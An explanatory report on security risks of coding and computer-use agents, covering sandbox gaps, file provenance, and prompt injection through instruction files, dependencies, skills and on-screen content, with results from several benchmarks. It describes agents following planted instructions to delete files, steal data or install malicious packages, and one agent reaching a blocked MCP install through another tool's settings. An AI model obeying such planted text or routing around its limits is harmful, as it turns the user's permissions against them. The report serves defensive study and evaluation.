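A sandbox seems to have failed when a program automatically runs the agent's work, with permissions the agent lacked, before anyone could have looked at it. The sandbox is harder to blame if Maya reads new code, decides it is good and runs it, since she wanted the agent to write code for her to run. But pressing a key doesn't always mean she has made that decision. When she built the shop program, she knew about the download because she had asked for it. If the agent had added a command she didn't know about, the same keypress would have run that command without her deciding to run it.

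### Deny by default, and protect the files that start programs

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends denying everything that the rules don't specifically allow. The agent may read and write files in its project folder, except configuration files, and perform a few other approved operations. The user decides whether to allow anything else, though a company can forbid some actions entirely. The opposite design allows everything except what a list forbids. Cohen and colleagues object that such a list has to cover every dangerous service and feature of the operating system, so one omission can defeat it.

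Denying access by default is a good way to keep the agent away from local services such as Docker. It protects the project folder less, because the agent needs to write there, so that folder needs more specific rules.

NVIDIA's answer is to stop agents from changing any file that configures an agent or an extension, even inside the project and even with the user's approval. These files include those that define hooks, which are commands that a tool runs at set moments, and those that start MCP servers. The user has to edit them by hand. Codex applies part of this idea by default by keeping Git's data folder and two folders of agent settings read-only inside a writable project. OpenAI's *Permissions* shows a custom profile that also protects editor settings.

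A ban makes sense for hooks, which an agent rarely has a good reason to change, but it can't cover Maya's build file, because changing that file was the task. Cohen and colleagues recommend explicit approval whenever an agent creates or modifies something that the host will run automatically. That would at least single out the one line in the build file from the dozens of ordinary edits around it.

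*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) proposes that the user review an agent's changes after the agent writes them and before they are used. Its filesystem, YoloFS, stages the changes, holding them for review and preserving the original files until the user commits the changes. If other programs can read only the originals until then, VS Code would keep using the old build file until Maya accepted the new one. She could still miss a bad line and accept it, but no program would have run it before she had a chance to review it.

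### Recording which files the agent wrote

A record of which files the agent wrote, usually called provenance, would let a harness or an editor treat those files differently from Maya's own. It would also help someone find out, after an incident, why the build downloaded something.

Version control is the simplest way to see which files an agent changed. OpenAI advises Codex users to start with no uncommitted changes of their own, so that the agent's edits are easy to isolate and undo. But Git doesn't show changes to files that the project's settings exclude, and these often include installed packages and build output, both of which contain programs. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, notes that agents often leave visible traces, such as naming themselves as co-author of a commit, but users can switch all of these off. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*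 (2026) discusses Agent Trace and similar proposals, which would record the affected files or lines more systematically.

All of these methods concern what the agent changed. They don't show which program used the file afterwards. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, follow files on Linux from the kernel, where a monitor can see reads and writes by any process. Their program marks the agent's process, and the mark then spreads by four rules:

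- A new process inherits its parent's mark.
- When a marked process writes to a file, the file gets the mark.
- When an unmarked process reads a marked file, the process gets the mark.
- When a marked child process ends, its parent gets the mark.

In Maya's example, the build file would get a mark when Codex edited it. The build tool would pick up the mark by reading the file and pass it on to the download program it started. The log would therefore connect the afternoon's download to the morning's edit, even though Codex never started that build. In a controlled test, Agent-Warden reconstructed a similar chain that was missing from the agent's own log. It slowed the computer by 0.2% to 3.5% in the workloads the researchers measured.

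The weakness of this approach is that marks spread easily. Once Maya's editor has read one file from the agent, the editor's process is marked too, and so is every file she saves from it, including those she wrote entirely herself. Cui and colleagues accept some false connections to avoid losing real ones, and they don't claim that a mark proves data moved. That is reasonable for an investigation, which works backwards from a known event, but marks would be a poor basis for blocking programs because most of the project might be marked after an hour of normal work. Agent-Warden records what happens but doesn't stop it.

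### One policy for the agent and its helpers

Maya's two builds differed because a policy applied to the morning build but not to the afternoon one. Cohen and colleagues recommend that, where possible, helper programs run under the same policy as the agent's direct commands. NVIDIA recommends putting the whole editor and everything it starts in the sandbox and, if possible, running these programs under a separate user account. The afternoon build would then have hit the same network block as the morning build, and Maya would have had to approve the download.

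The drawback is that the editor needs access that the agent doesn't. Maya may use it to send code to her company's servers with her SSH key, or to open a second project. Any exception she makes for herself also applies to whatever the agent has left in the build file, unless the sandbox can distinguish that from her own actions. The policy also applies only inside the sandbox, so if she runs the build in an ordinary terminal window, it has her full permissions again.

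A system can instead leave the editor alone and control the risky writes. In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) tested eight cases of harmful later use. All eight succeeded against an ordinary command sandbox, but none did once a single policy covered the agent's file operations and the programs it started. In five of the eight, the system held the write for a person to review, so the result depends partly on how carefully that person reads. The restrictions also interfered with normal work. The prototype completed 43 of 46 single operations, but only four of seven longer workflows, even with a simulated reviewer who approved every request.

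## Hostile instructions in what terminal agents read

Suppose Maya asks her agent to find out why a payment library in the shop program has stopped working. The agent reads the library's documentation, runs the tests and searches the library's public issue list, where a stranger has left a comment containing instructions for AI agents. The documentation, test results and comment all enter the same context as her request. If the model treats the comment as an instruction, the harness may carry it out with Maya's permissions.

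The roles that Codex assigns to items in the context don't rule this out, because a role is one more piece of input. Its effect depends on what the model learned in training, and no separate program checks that only Maya's words influenced the tool call. A coding agent can't reliably distinguish the text it reads from the instructions it should follow, as Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. He says this is because the agent processes everything in the context with the same authority, but that is an overstatement, since models differ greatly in how often they follow injected text.

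### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language most programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose Maya's helper looks up orders by customer name and builds each command by pasting the name into a line of SQL. The database runs the whole line as a command, so a customer whose "name" contains SQL can change what the command does.

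Parameterised queries prevent this. The helper sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The database works out the command's structure without the name, then treats the name only as a value. This protects against every possible name, including ones the programmer didn't anticipate.

A language model has no equivalent step. It takes in a single sequence of text, and ordinary language has no grammar that separates commands from information. Many tasks also require the agent to act on what it reads. If the library's documentation says to install a certain compiler first, Maya probably wants the agent to do so, and she might also want it to try a setting suggested in the issue list. Even if every passage were reliably labeled with its author, the model would still have to judge which suggestions serve her request.

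### What a terminal agent reads, and who can write it

An attacker needs a way to get text into the context, and some ways are much easier than others.

| Input | Who can write it | How it enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| Project documents and source code | Anyone whose changes the project accepts | The agent opens the file |
| Issues and comments | On a public project, usually anyone with an account | The agent looks them up |
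| Web pages | The site's owner, and often its commenters | The agent searches or follows a link |
| Dependencies | Each package's maintainers, or someone who takes over their account | The agent reads the package, or the package prints a message |
| Plugins, skills and MCP servers | The publisher, including in later updates | The harness loads a description, and further text when the agent uses them |
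| Instruction files | The user, colleagues, or anyone who can put a file in the folder | The harness loads them automatically |

Command output has no row of its own because it can contain text from any of these sources. For example, a failing test may print a message that a dependency's author wrote.

Maya can judge the first row by whether she trusts her colleagues. Dependencies are harder to judge, because one package often brings in dozens of others whose maintainers she has never heard of. Issues and web pages are the easiest places for an outsider to plant instructions, but the attacker can't be sure an agent will read them.

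### Instruction files

Codex looks for a file called AGENTS.md, and Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md. These files normally contain advice, such as which command runs the tests or which folders to leave alone. The harness loads them without a request from the model, so they influence every step of the session, as well as later sessions in the same folder.

An attacker using an ordinary document has to get the model to mistake information for an instruction. Models are trained to follow instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, so an attacker using one only needs the model to be wrong about who wrote it. The AI Now Institute, which researches AI policy, suggests that Claude Code and Codex may be more lenient towards these files even when they come from an untrusted source. It cites an earlier case in which security engineers used a CLAUDE.md file to get Claude Code to help attack a login system.

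*AutoRedClaw* (2026) measured both kinds of attack. Codex with GPT-5.4 carried out the attacker's goal in 23.3% of ordinary injection cases and 63.3% of cases with a planted AGENTS.md file. For Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 16.7% and 13.3%. Each agent had 30 planted-file cases, so the rise for Codex is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall for Claude Code is too small to indicate a real difference.

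The harness seems to have mattered as well. When Sonnet 4.5 ran in OpenClaw, attacks through the instruction file succeeded in 86.7% of cases. Claude Code had a better result, but it also completed the user's task only 36.7% of the time in the ordinary injection tests, compared with 70.0% for Codex. An agent that acts on less of what it reads will also carry out fewer of an attacker's instructions.

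### Plugins and skills

Skills combine code with instructions for the model, and a plugin may bundle several skills with hooks and MCP servers. Users install both like any other software, often from public collections.

Research from January 2026, cited in Gore's *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026), found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of skills and patterns strongly indicating malicious intent in 5.2%. As with the scans of MCP servers, these percentages depend on what the scanner counts as suspicious. Even so, a user who installs twenty skills without looking at them has good reason to worry that at least one is unsafe.

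If Maya asks her agent whether a new skill is safe, the agent has to read the skill, which puts any hostile instructions into the agent's context. A separate scanner can examine the skill first and return only its verdict.

### Measured success rates

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested coding agents on poisoned repositories in which the attacker had changed one file. The attacker didn't control the user's request, and the researchers varied its wording to measure its effect. They recorded the attack success rate and how often the agent alerted the user. The table shows two tasks with the standard wording. In the first, the user asked the agent to prepare the project's environment, and the injection was in a configuration file. In the second, the injection was in a test file.

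| Agent and model | Configuration file: success | Configuration file: alert | Test file: success | Test file: alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 33.3% | 51.3% | 10.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 32.5% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 17.1% | 20.0% | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% | 38.9% | 12.5% | 7.5% |

When both harnesses ran GPT-5.4, attacks through the test file succeeded more than four times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. An attack success rate for a model alone can therefore mislead someone choosing a product. The low alert rates are also worrying, because a user who receives no warning has little reason to look for damage.

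When the request to prepare the environment was vague and full of typos, the success rate of attacks on Claude Code rose from 5.6% to 14.3%. Each figure comes from at most about 40 runs, so the difference is only about three runs. Claude Code's alert rate fell from 38.9% to 14.3%, which is better evidence that wording matters.

Companies' own tests of newer models give much lower figures. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 reports a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario and could change the attack after seeing how the model responded. VentureBeat reports that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without added safeguards, but did far worse on a graphical interface. Its perfect coding score probably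 owes more to weaker attacks than to greater resistance, since attackers had several more months to improve their methods before the later test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. In October, Anthropic reported that its cheaper Haiku 5.5 largely matched its frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), most of those tests left out the safeguards Anthropic adds in production, so the results mainly reflect the model itself. None of these results covers the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, whose system card thezvi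 reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reports that the model's failure rate is low for attacks typed directly into the chat and higher for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. The higher rate is the relevant one for a terminal agent.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found much larger differences between companies' models in tests built mostly around office and legal work. Indirect attacks succeeded 58.1% of the time against GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's own agent software, but only 9.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's. The rate for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters was 30.9%, lower than for the company's hosted models, because its limited context made it miss some of the injected text. A low attack success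 rate can thus result from a model reading less, and a better model of the same kind might be easier to attack.

### One attempt and many

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from a benchmark developed by the security company Gray Swan. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The benchmark includes graphical computer use, so these figures don't describe terminal work alone.

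If every attempt had the same chance p of success, and each was independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

For Opus 5, p is 0.002 and k is 15. The chance that all 15 attempts fail is 0.998^15, or about 0.970, which leaves a 3.0% chance that at least one succeeds. The same calculation for Opus 4.8 gives 7.2%. Both predictions are higher than the measured rates.

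The attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. If attacks never succeed in 98 of 100 scenarios and succeed one time in ten in the other two, the average success rate on one attempt is 0.2%, the same as for Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, an attacker has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in each of the two weak scenarios but still no chance in the other 98, so the overall rate is only about 1.6%. An adaptive attacker can do better, since each failure provides information for the next attempt.

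The meaning of a percentage therefore depends on what it counts. If the 0.41% for Fable 5 is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, that chance is 0.41%.

An attacker can get as many chances by reaching many users as by repeatedly attacking one. If a thousand people's agents read the same poisoned page and each has a 0.2% chance of following its instructions, the attacker can expect about two victims. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of that model, had an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts, ten times Opus 5's, and GPT-5.5 had a rate of 20.8%.

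These averages are also a poor guide to how well the best available attack works. Willison (2026) reports a claim by Johann Rehberger, an experienced prompt injection researcher, that one attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 worked 80% of the time despite its automatic reviewer. An attacker needs only one such method, so a model with a very low average can still be easy to attack until someone finds and fixes the weakness.

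### Laboratory demonstrations and observed attacks

In July 2026, the AI Now Institute demonstrated that text planted in an open-source library could lead Claude Code and Codex to run a malicious program when the user had asked only for a security review. The researchers built the poisoned library themselves, so the demonstration does not show that anyone has used this method in a real attack.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported in October 2026 that a coding agent on a customer's machine had followed a planted instruction file and tried to install a known malicious package, which Forever's software blocked. Forever didn't observe how the file got there, but it showed in its own laboratory tests that a website could have delivered such a file and that both Codex and Claude Code could be attacked this way.

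Forever sells protection against such attacks, and the one case it reports can't show how common they are. It also says that about half its customers run agents in their downloads folder. Those users are exposed to hostile files, but they may not have received any.

Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because their agents are meant to follow instruction files. That seems too generous to the vendors. Browsers on Windows and macOS usually mark files that came from the internet, and a harness could block a marked instruction file until the user had read it. Until harnesses do this, users can avoid starting an agent in their downloads folder.

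In at least one other real attempt, described by AI Now, the maintainer of jqwik, a library for testing Java programs, added an instruction for coding agents to delete the jqwik tests and code in users' projects. Claude Code noticed the instruction and stopped, but some other agents didn't. AI Now also cites attacks on thousands of GitHub repositories and on PyTorch's Lightning library. Those attacks used ordinary malicious code, but they show that outsiders can change files that many agents will later read.

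### Training, marking and verification

Companies train models to ignore instructions in outside material. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* lists this training as a protection in the model, separate from the sandbox and network settings in the product. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 suggests that training makes models less likely to follow such instructions, but it doesn't rule this out. Mahammadli believes training can't remove the weakness. He points out that in AI Now's demonstration, more advanced models sometimes noticed inconsistencies and ran the program anyway.

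The harness can also mark outside content, for example by putting a web page between labelled boundaries and telling the model to treat everything inside as information. This gives the model a useful clue, but unlike the placeholder in a database query, it doesn't stop the text from acting as an instruction. The label can also be wrong about who wrote the text. If Maya pastes an error message from a website into her request, it arrives as part of her own message. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text among the things that developers may need to change their prompts or harness to handle.

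Strengthening the written security instructions in an agent's prompt may also help. IT-Online's *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (2026) describes a study in which Roshan and Nagesh did this for a coding agent. The success rate of single-message attacks fell from 19.48% to 2.60%, but that of attacks over several exchanges fell only from 75% to 46.88%. These percentages are consistent with as few as 77 single-message attacks and 32 longer ones, so the exact sizes of the improvements are uncertain. Stronger instructions can't be the main defence, though, because nearly half of the longer attacks still succeeded.

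Verification means checking material before the agent uses it. A company can keep a list of approved plugins, lock each one to the version it examined, and check a digital signature to confirm the publisher. A signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest, or that nobody has taken over its account, so the company still has to inspect the contents. None of this helps with issues and web pages, which are often new each time the agent reads them.

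AI Now concludes that organisations with safety-critical operations should not let an agent take in untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. Followed strictly, this rule would exclude most coding agents, since nearly every project depends on code from strangers. Mahammadli concludes more narrowly that the danger comes from combining untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment in one process with only a classifier as protection. His version is more useful because it leaves room to separate the three, or to limit the damage when an injection succeeds.

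### Controls delivered through the harness

Controls in the harness don't depend on the model recognising an attack. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5, it added an open-source sandbox and a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). But a company whose developers use several agents would have to configure such protections on every laptop. Gore examined whether a security team could instead build existing controls into a harness and distribute it to everyone.

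His study assumes a developer with no security training who works on a local computer and lets the agent act without approval. The hostile material comes from web pages, repository files and skills. Gore wrote 23 tests based on a list of ten risks for AI agents from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. He tested four kinds of control:

- A commercial filter looked for hostile content before it reached the model.
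- An outside service, SandyClaw, examined skills before installation.
- Rules in the harness blocked certain commands, such as those that delete files.
- A sandbox called nono limited access to files and the network.

Gore first ran the tests on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, with and without the controls. He then ran them on Pi, a small open-source harness, and on SHarD, his extension of Pi. SHarD includes every control except the content filter. It installs with one command and restarts itself inside the sandbox if it is running outside.

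A pass counted as one point and a failure as zero. A mixed result, such as when an agent repeated a hostile instruction without obeying it, counted as half a point. The table gives each score before and after Gore added the controls. The number of tests in each of the last three categories is inferred from his percentages.

| Control | Tests | Claude Code | Codex | Pi, then SHarD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
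| Content filter | 9 | 66.7% → 66.7% | 61.1% → 61.1% | 37.5% → 44.4% (no filter) |
| Skill scanning | 6 | 58.3% → 100% | 16.7% → 75.0% | 58.3% → 100% |
| Command rules | 2 | 50.0% → 100% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 50.0% → 100% |
| Sandbox | 6 | 58.3% → 100% | 50.0% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 100% |
| All tests | 23 | 60.9% → 87.0% | 45.7% → 69.6% | 52.3% → 78.3% |

Gore emphasises an "adjusted" score that excludes the content filter's tests. SHarD and Claude Code both scored 100% on it, and Codex scored 75%. The 100% represents 14 tests, each designed to show whether a control worked at all. Gore tested the command rules and most of the sandbox with simple prompts rather than hidden attacks. The results support his claim that controls can keep working when a company distributes them inside a harness, but they don't show how well those controls would withstand a skilled attacker.

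The nine tests of hostile content are the closest to prompt injection, and the controls achieved almost nothing in them. The commercial filter triggered in only one. It also flagged the skill scanner as an attack and interrupted it, so Gore had to turn the filter off during other tests. SHarD scored well below Claude Code on these nine tests. Its one unexpected pass came when the agent happened to find the skill scanner's instructions and became more cautious, which did not happen again in similar tests.

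Skill scanning worked better but took between 1 minute 49 seconds and 8 minutes 13 seconds, compared with 18 to 30 seconds without it. A developer who installs a few skills a month could accept that delay, but not for every web page. Gore acknowledges that the command rules cover only the shell tool, so an agent can delete a file by another route. Li and colleagues found the same gap in other harnesses. Controls can also conflict with each other, as when nono's network filter did not work with Codex because both programs tried to manage the same connection.

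In one test, Gore asked plain Pi to install a malicious MCP server. Pi doesn't support MCP servers, so the agent searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there. A rule in Pi about MCP servers would not have covered this, because Pi never loaded the server. A sandbox that kept the agent out of Claude Code's settings folder would have stopped the installation, whether or not the model recognised the request as hostile.

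## Attacks on agents that operate the screen

A single screenshot can give a computer-use agent's model content from several sources. Suppose Maya asks the agent to answer the customer emails in her webmail. The first screenshot shows subject lines written by customers, an advertiser's banner beside the inbox, and a notification of a chat message that may be from a stranger.

Visual prompt injection is prompt injection through what appears on the screen. To attempt it, an attacker only needs to put text where the agent will see it. A terminal agent's harness can trace each piece of text to the file or command it came from, so it can mark a web page as outside material. But a screenshot mixes text from many authors, and nothing in the image reliably separates Maya's own notes from an advertiser's text.

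The agent also uses accounts that Maya is already signed in to, so an attacker who misleads it doesn't need her password or a browser flaw.

### Why a rule can't classify a click

A harness can refuse a shell command because of the program it names or the folder it would change. Such rules have gaps, but they can check the operation stated in the command. A left click at (512, 742) specifies only a position, and the same click could open a message on one screen, delete one on the next and confirm a payment on a third. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) contrasts such clicks with a tool for sending email, whose arguments are the recipient, the subject and the text. A rule can compare the recipient with a list of approved addresses, but a click's coordinates give it nothing comparable to check.

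To classify a click, the harness must identify what is under the pointer. It can read the button's name from the browser or the accessibility interface, but a web page's author chooses that name, and a button called "Close" can do anything. It can also show the screenshot to a second model, but an attacker may be able to mislead that model too. In either case, the page may change between the check and the click.

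Coarser rules, such as Claude Code's limits on which applications the agent may use, still work because they don't depend on what a click means. However, they don't help much when the permitted application is a browser signed in to a dozen accounts. Another option is to apply rules to the browser's web requests, since making a purchase or sending a message sends a request to a particular address. Foerster and colleagues think this suits browser agents but is hard to extend to a whole desktop, because desktop applications have no common layer where a program could intercept their actions.

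### VPI-Bench

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests how often agents follow instructions that an attacker has placed on the screen. In its threat model, the user gives the agent an innocent task and doesn't watch it work. The attacker doesn't know the user's request or which agent will see the instructions, and places them where agents are likely to look. A person would easily notice most of these attacks.

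The researchers built working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. The hostile text appeared in a pop-up on the first three, in a chat message on Messenger, and in an email in the email client. Of the 306 cases, 219 required access to the computer as well as the browser. About a quarter of the attacks were meant to make unauthorised changes, such as deleting a file, a fifth to leak private data, and the rest to do both.

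Three language models read the record of each run and voted on whether the agent had attempted the hostile task and whether it had completed it. The majority vote matched human labels in 98% of cases for attempts and 95% for completions.

The table gives the results for two Claude models in Anthropic's computer-use software, which had full access to a test machine. Each cell shows the share of cases attempted, then the share completed.

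| Platform | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5.6%, 4.4% | 47.8%, 31.7% |
| Booking.com | 17.8%, 12.2% | 59.4%, 36.7% |
| BBC News | 1.1%, 0.0% | 19.4%, 16.7% |
| Messenger | 53.9%, 51.3% | 59.0%, 46.2% |
| Email | 46.2%, 44.9% | 38.5%, 37.2% |

The newer model was much easier to mislead with pop-ups. On Booking.com, it recognised the attack in 16.7% of cases, compared with 64.4% for the older model. Both models did badly with messages and emails, though the Messenger percentages may be based on only 13 cases, each run three times.

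Attacks worked better when they resembled the user's task. In a separate comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the hostile task in 96.7% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.7% when the user had asked for a summary. An agent that is already writing messages seems to treat another message as part of its task. Asking the agent to answer her customers is therefore riskier for Maya than asking it to summarise their messages.

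Cao and colleagues also tested six models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, in Browser Use, an open-source harness limited to the web. On the three sites with pop-ups, these agents attempted 94.7% to 100% of the attacks. The researchers credit Anthropic's training and its extra layer of protection for the lower rates in the table. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because the two groups of agents faced different cases and because, on Messenger, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed fewer attacks in Browser Use (16.7%) than in Anthropic's own software (46.2%). Adding a warning about attacks to the agents' instructions made no consistent difference.

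### RedTeamCUA

Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *RedTeamCUA*, studied attacks that begin on a website and take effect on the user's computer. They object that pop-ups give an attacker too much control over a page, so their attacker can write only where ordinary users can, in a forum comment, a chat message or a shared file. But they assume the attacker guesses the user's task correctly. If the user wants to install a program, the attacker presents the hostile text as a necessary first step of the installation.

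The test computer is a virtual machine running Ubuntu Linux, based on OSWorld, a collection of realistic desktop tasks. It connects to private copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site, so a misled agent can't harm anyone. The researchers paired each of nine harmless tasks with each of 24 hostile goals, which involve stealing files, damaging data or making the computer unusable. They worded each pair in four ways, for a total of 864 cases.

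After each run, scripts check whether the attack worked, for example whether a file was deleted. A language model, GPT-4o, separately judges whether the agent tried to carry out the attack. Each case runs three times and counts as a success if any run succeeds. In the main test, the agent starts on the page with the hostile text, so that failing to find the page isn't mistaken for resisting the attack.

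| Agent | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general harness | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, general harness | 64.3% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general harness | 59.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Operator, every check approved | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, every check refused | 14.1% | 7.6% |

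Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent of early 2025, paused to ask the user before critical actions and when it suspected a prompt injection. The last two rows show the results if the user always agrees and if the user stops every attack that triggers a check.

Agents also seemed to trust some sources more than others. Attacks with the same goals succeeded most often in the chat service, perhaps because a direct message looks more trustworthy than a public comment, or because sending a file is normal in a chat.

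### Attempting an attack and completing it

The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to steal a file in about half of the cases involving the forum or the file-sharing site, but it never succeeded. Counting only completed attacks would make it look safe there despite these attempts. Deleting a file takes one command, but to steal one the model had to find it, copy its contents and post them somewhere, and it failed partway through.

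A more capable model is more likely to reach the page with the hostile text. Liao and colleagues ran 50 cases from start to finish, so agents had to find that page themselves. They then sorted the outcomes by hand. They chose these cases because the attacks had succeeded most often against earlier agents, so the rates are far higher than for a typical case. Their counts can be used to split each result into three stages, and multiplying the three shares gives the overall attack success rate.

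| Agent | Reached the hostile text | Tried to follow it | Completed the attack | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 of 50 | 32 of 35 (91%) | 25 of 32 (78%) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39 of 50 | 30 of 39 (77%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 of 46 | 39 of 44 (89%) | 38 of 39 (97%) | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 25 (100%) | 50% |

Attacks succeeded 83% of the time overall against Opus 4.5, compared with 50% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.5 was no easier to persuade, but it almost always found the page and finished whatever it started. The overall rate against Opus 4.6 was also 50%, because it recognised the attack in half the cases and completed it in all the others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's clumsiness had partly protected its users, but newer models no longer provided that protection by early 2026.

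### OS-Harm and the use of a model as judge

A third benchmark, OS-Harm (2025), contains 150 tasks. Like RedTeamCUA, it runs the agent in a virtual machine and focuses on the operating system. Foerster and colleagues list it among the benchmarks in which attackers steal data or run their own code. According to Liao and colleagues, OS-Harm's browser is not isolated from the live web, so an agent that goes wrong during a test could affect real sites.

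OS-Harm also relies on a language model to decide whether the agent did something harmful. Liao and colleagues object that the hostile text in a test can mislead the judge as well as the agent. VPI-Bench's judges have the same weakness. They agreed well with people, but that agreement doesn't show how they would handle text written to fool them. Nothing on the screen can change the result of a script that checks whether a file is missing. But scripts miss attacks that the agent attempts and fails to complete, so RedTeamCUA uses a model to detect those attempts and scripts to detect successful attacks. An "attack success rate" from OS-Harm therefore isn't the same measurement as one from RedTeamCUA, even for the same agent.

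### Results for models released in 2026

Most of the models in these tests are out of date, and newer results come mainly from the companies that make the models. In February 2026, Anthropic published figures for attacks on Opus 4.6 when it operates a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards.

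Anthropic tested Opus 5, released in July, with an automated attacker from Gray Swan. The attacker trained directly on the 14 test scenarios and made 200 attempts at each. The safeguards in this test are probes, which inspect each tool result for injected instructions before the model acts on it. The table gives the results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

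| Model | Attempts, no probes | Scenarios, no probes | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |

The 0.54% for Opus 5 is about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Attacks in that scenario worked about once in 13 tries, and all 2,600 attempts in the other 13 failed. This is a great improvement on Opus 4.8, but 14 scenarios are too few to show how rare such weak spots are. Even if a fifth of all situations were vulnerable, a random sample of 14 would include no more than one vulnerable situation about 20% of the time.

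The probes cut successful attempts against Opus 4.8 by 28% in the screen test, compared with 70% in Anthropic's coding test. Anthropic doesn't give a reason for the difference, but hostile instructions may be harder to detect in an image than in text.

Anthropic also tested browser work in Cowork's harness, with ten attempts at each of 129 environments. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5, although Mythos 5 had nearly matched Opus 5 on the desktop. With auto mode, which adds a classifier that can block the agent's actions, no attack on either model succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out that this result depends on auto mode being on. Anthropic calls the test adaptive but also describes the attacks as part of a curated set of environments, so it's unclear whether anyone designed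 them to get past auto mode.

TechRepublic reports average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for the smaller Terra and 2.94% for Luna. These averages cover all of OpenAI's test environments and include no separate rate for screen control.

Gray Swan's benchmark, which grew out of a public competition, is the closest thing to a common test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the competition, in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. A model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its general ability did. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on many others, but attacks that worked on less resistant models rarely worked on more resistant ones.

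Gray Swan and its partners wrote 28 new scenarios for the benchmark and kept 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. OpenAI's own tests ranked the three models in the opposite order, so at least one of the two rankings is a poor guide to the risk on a user's computer. Claude's lead over GPT-5.6 is more convincing because Anthropic ran the benchmark on its own models without safeguards, while other companies' models may have had some.

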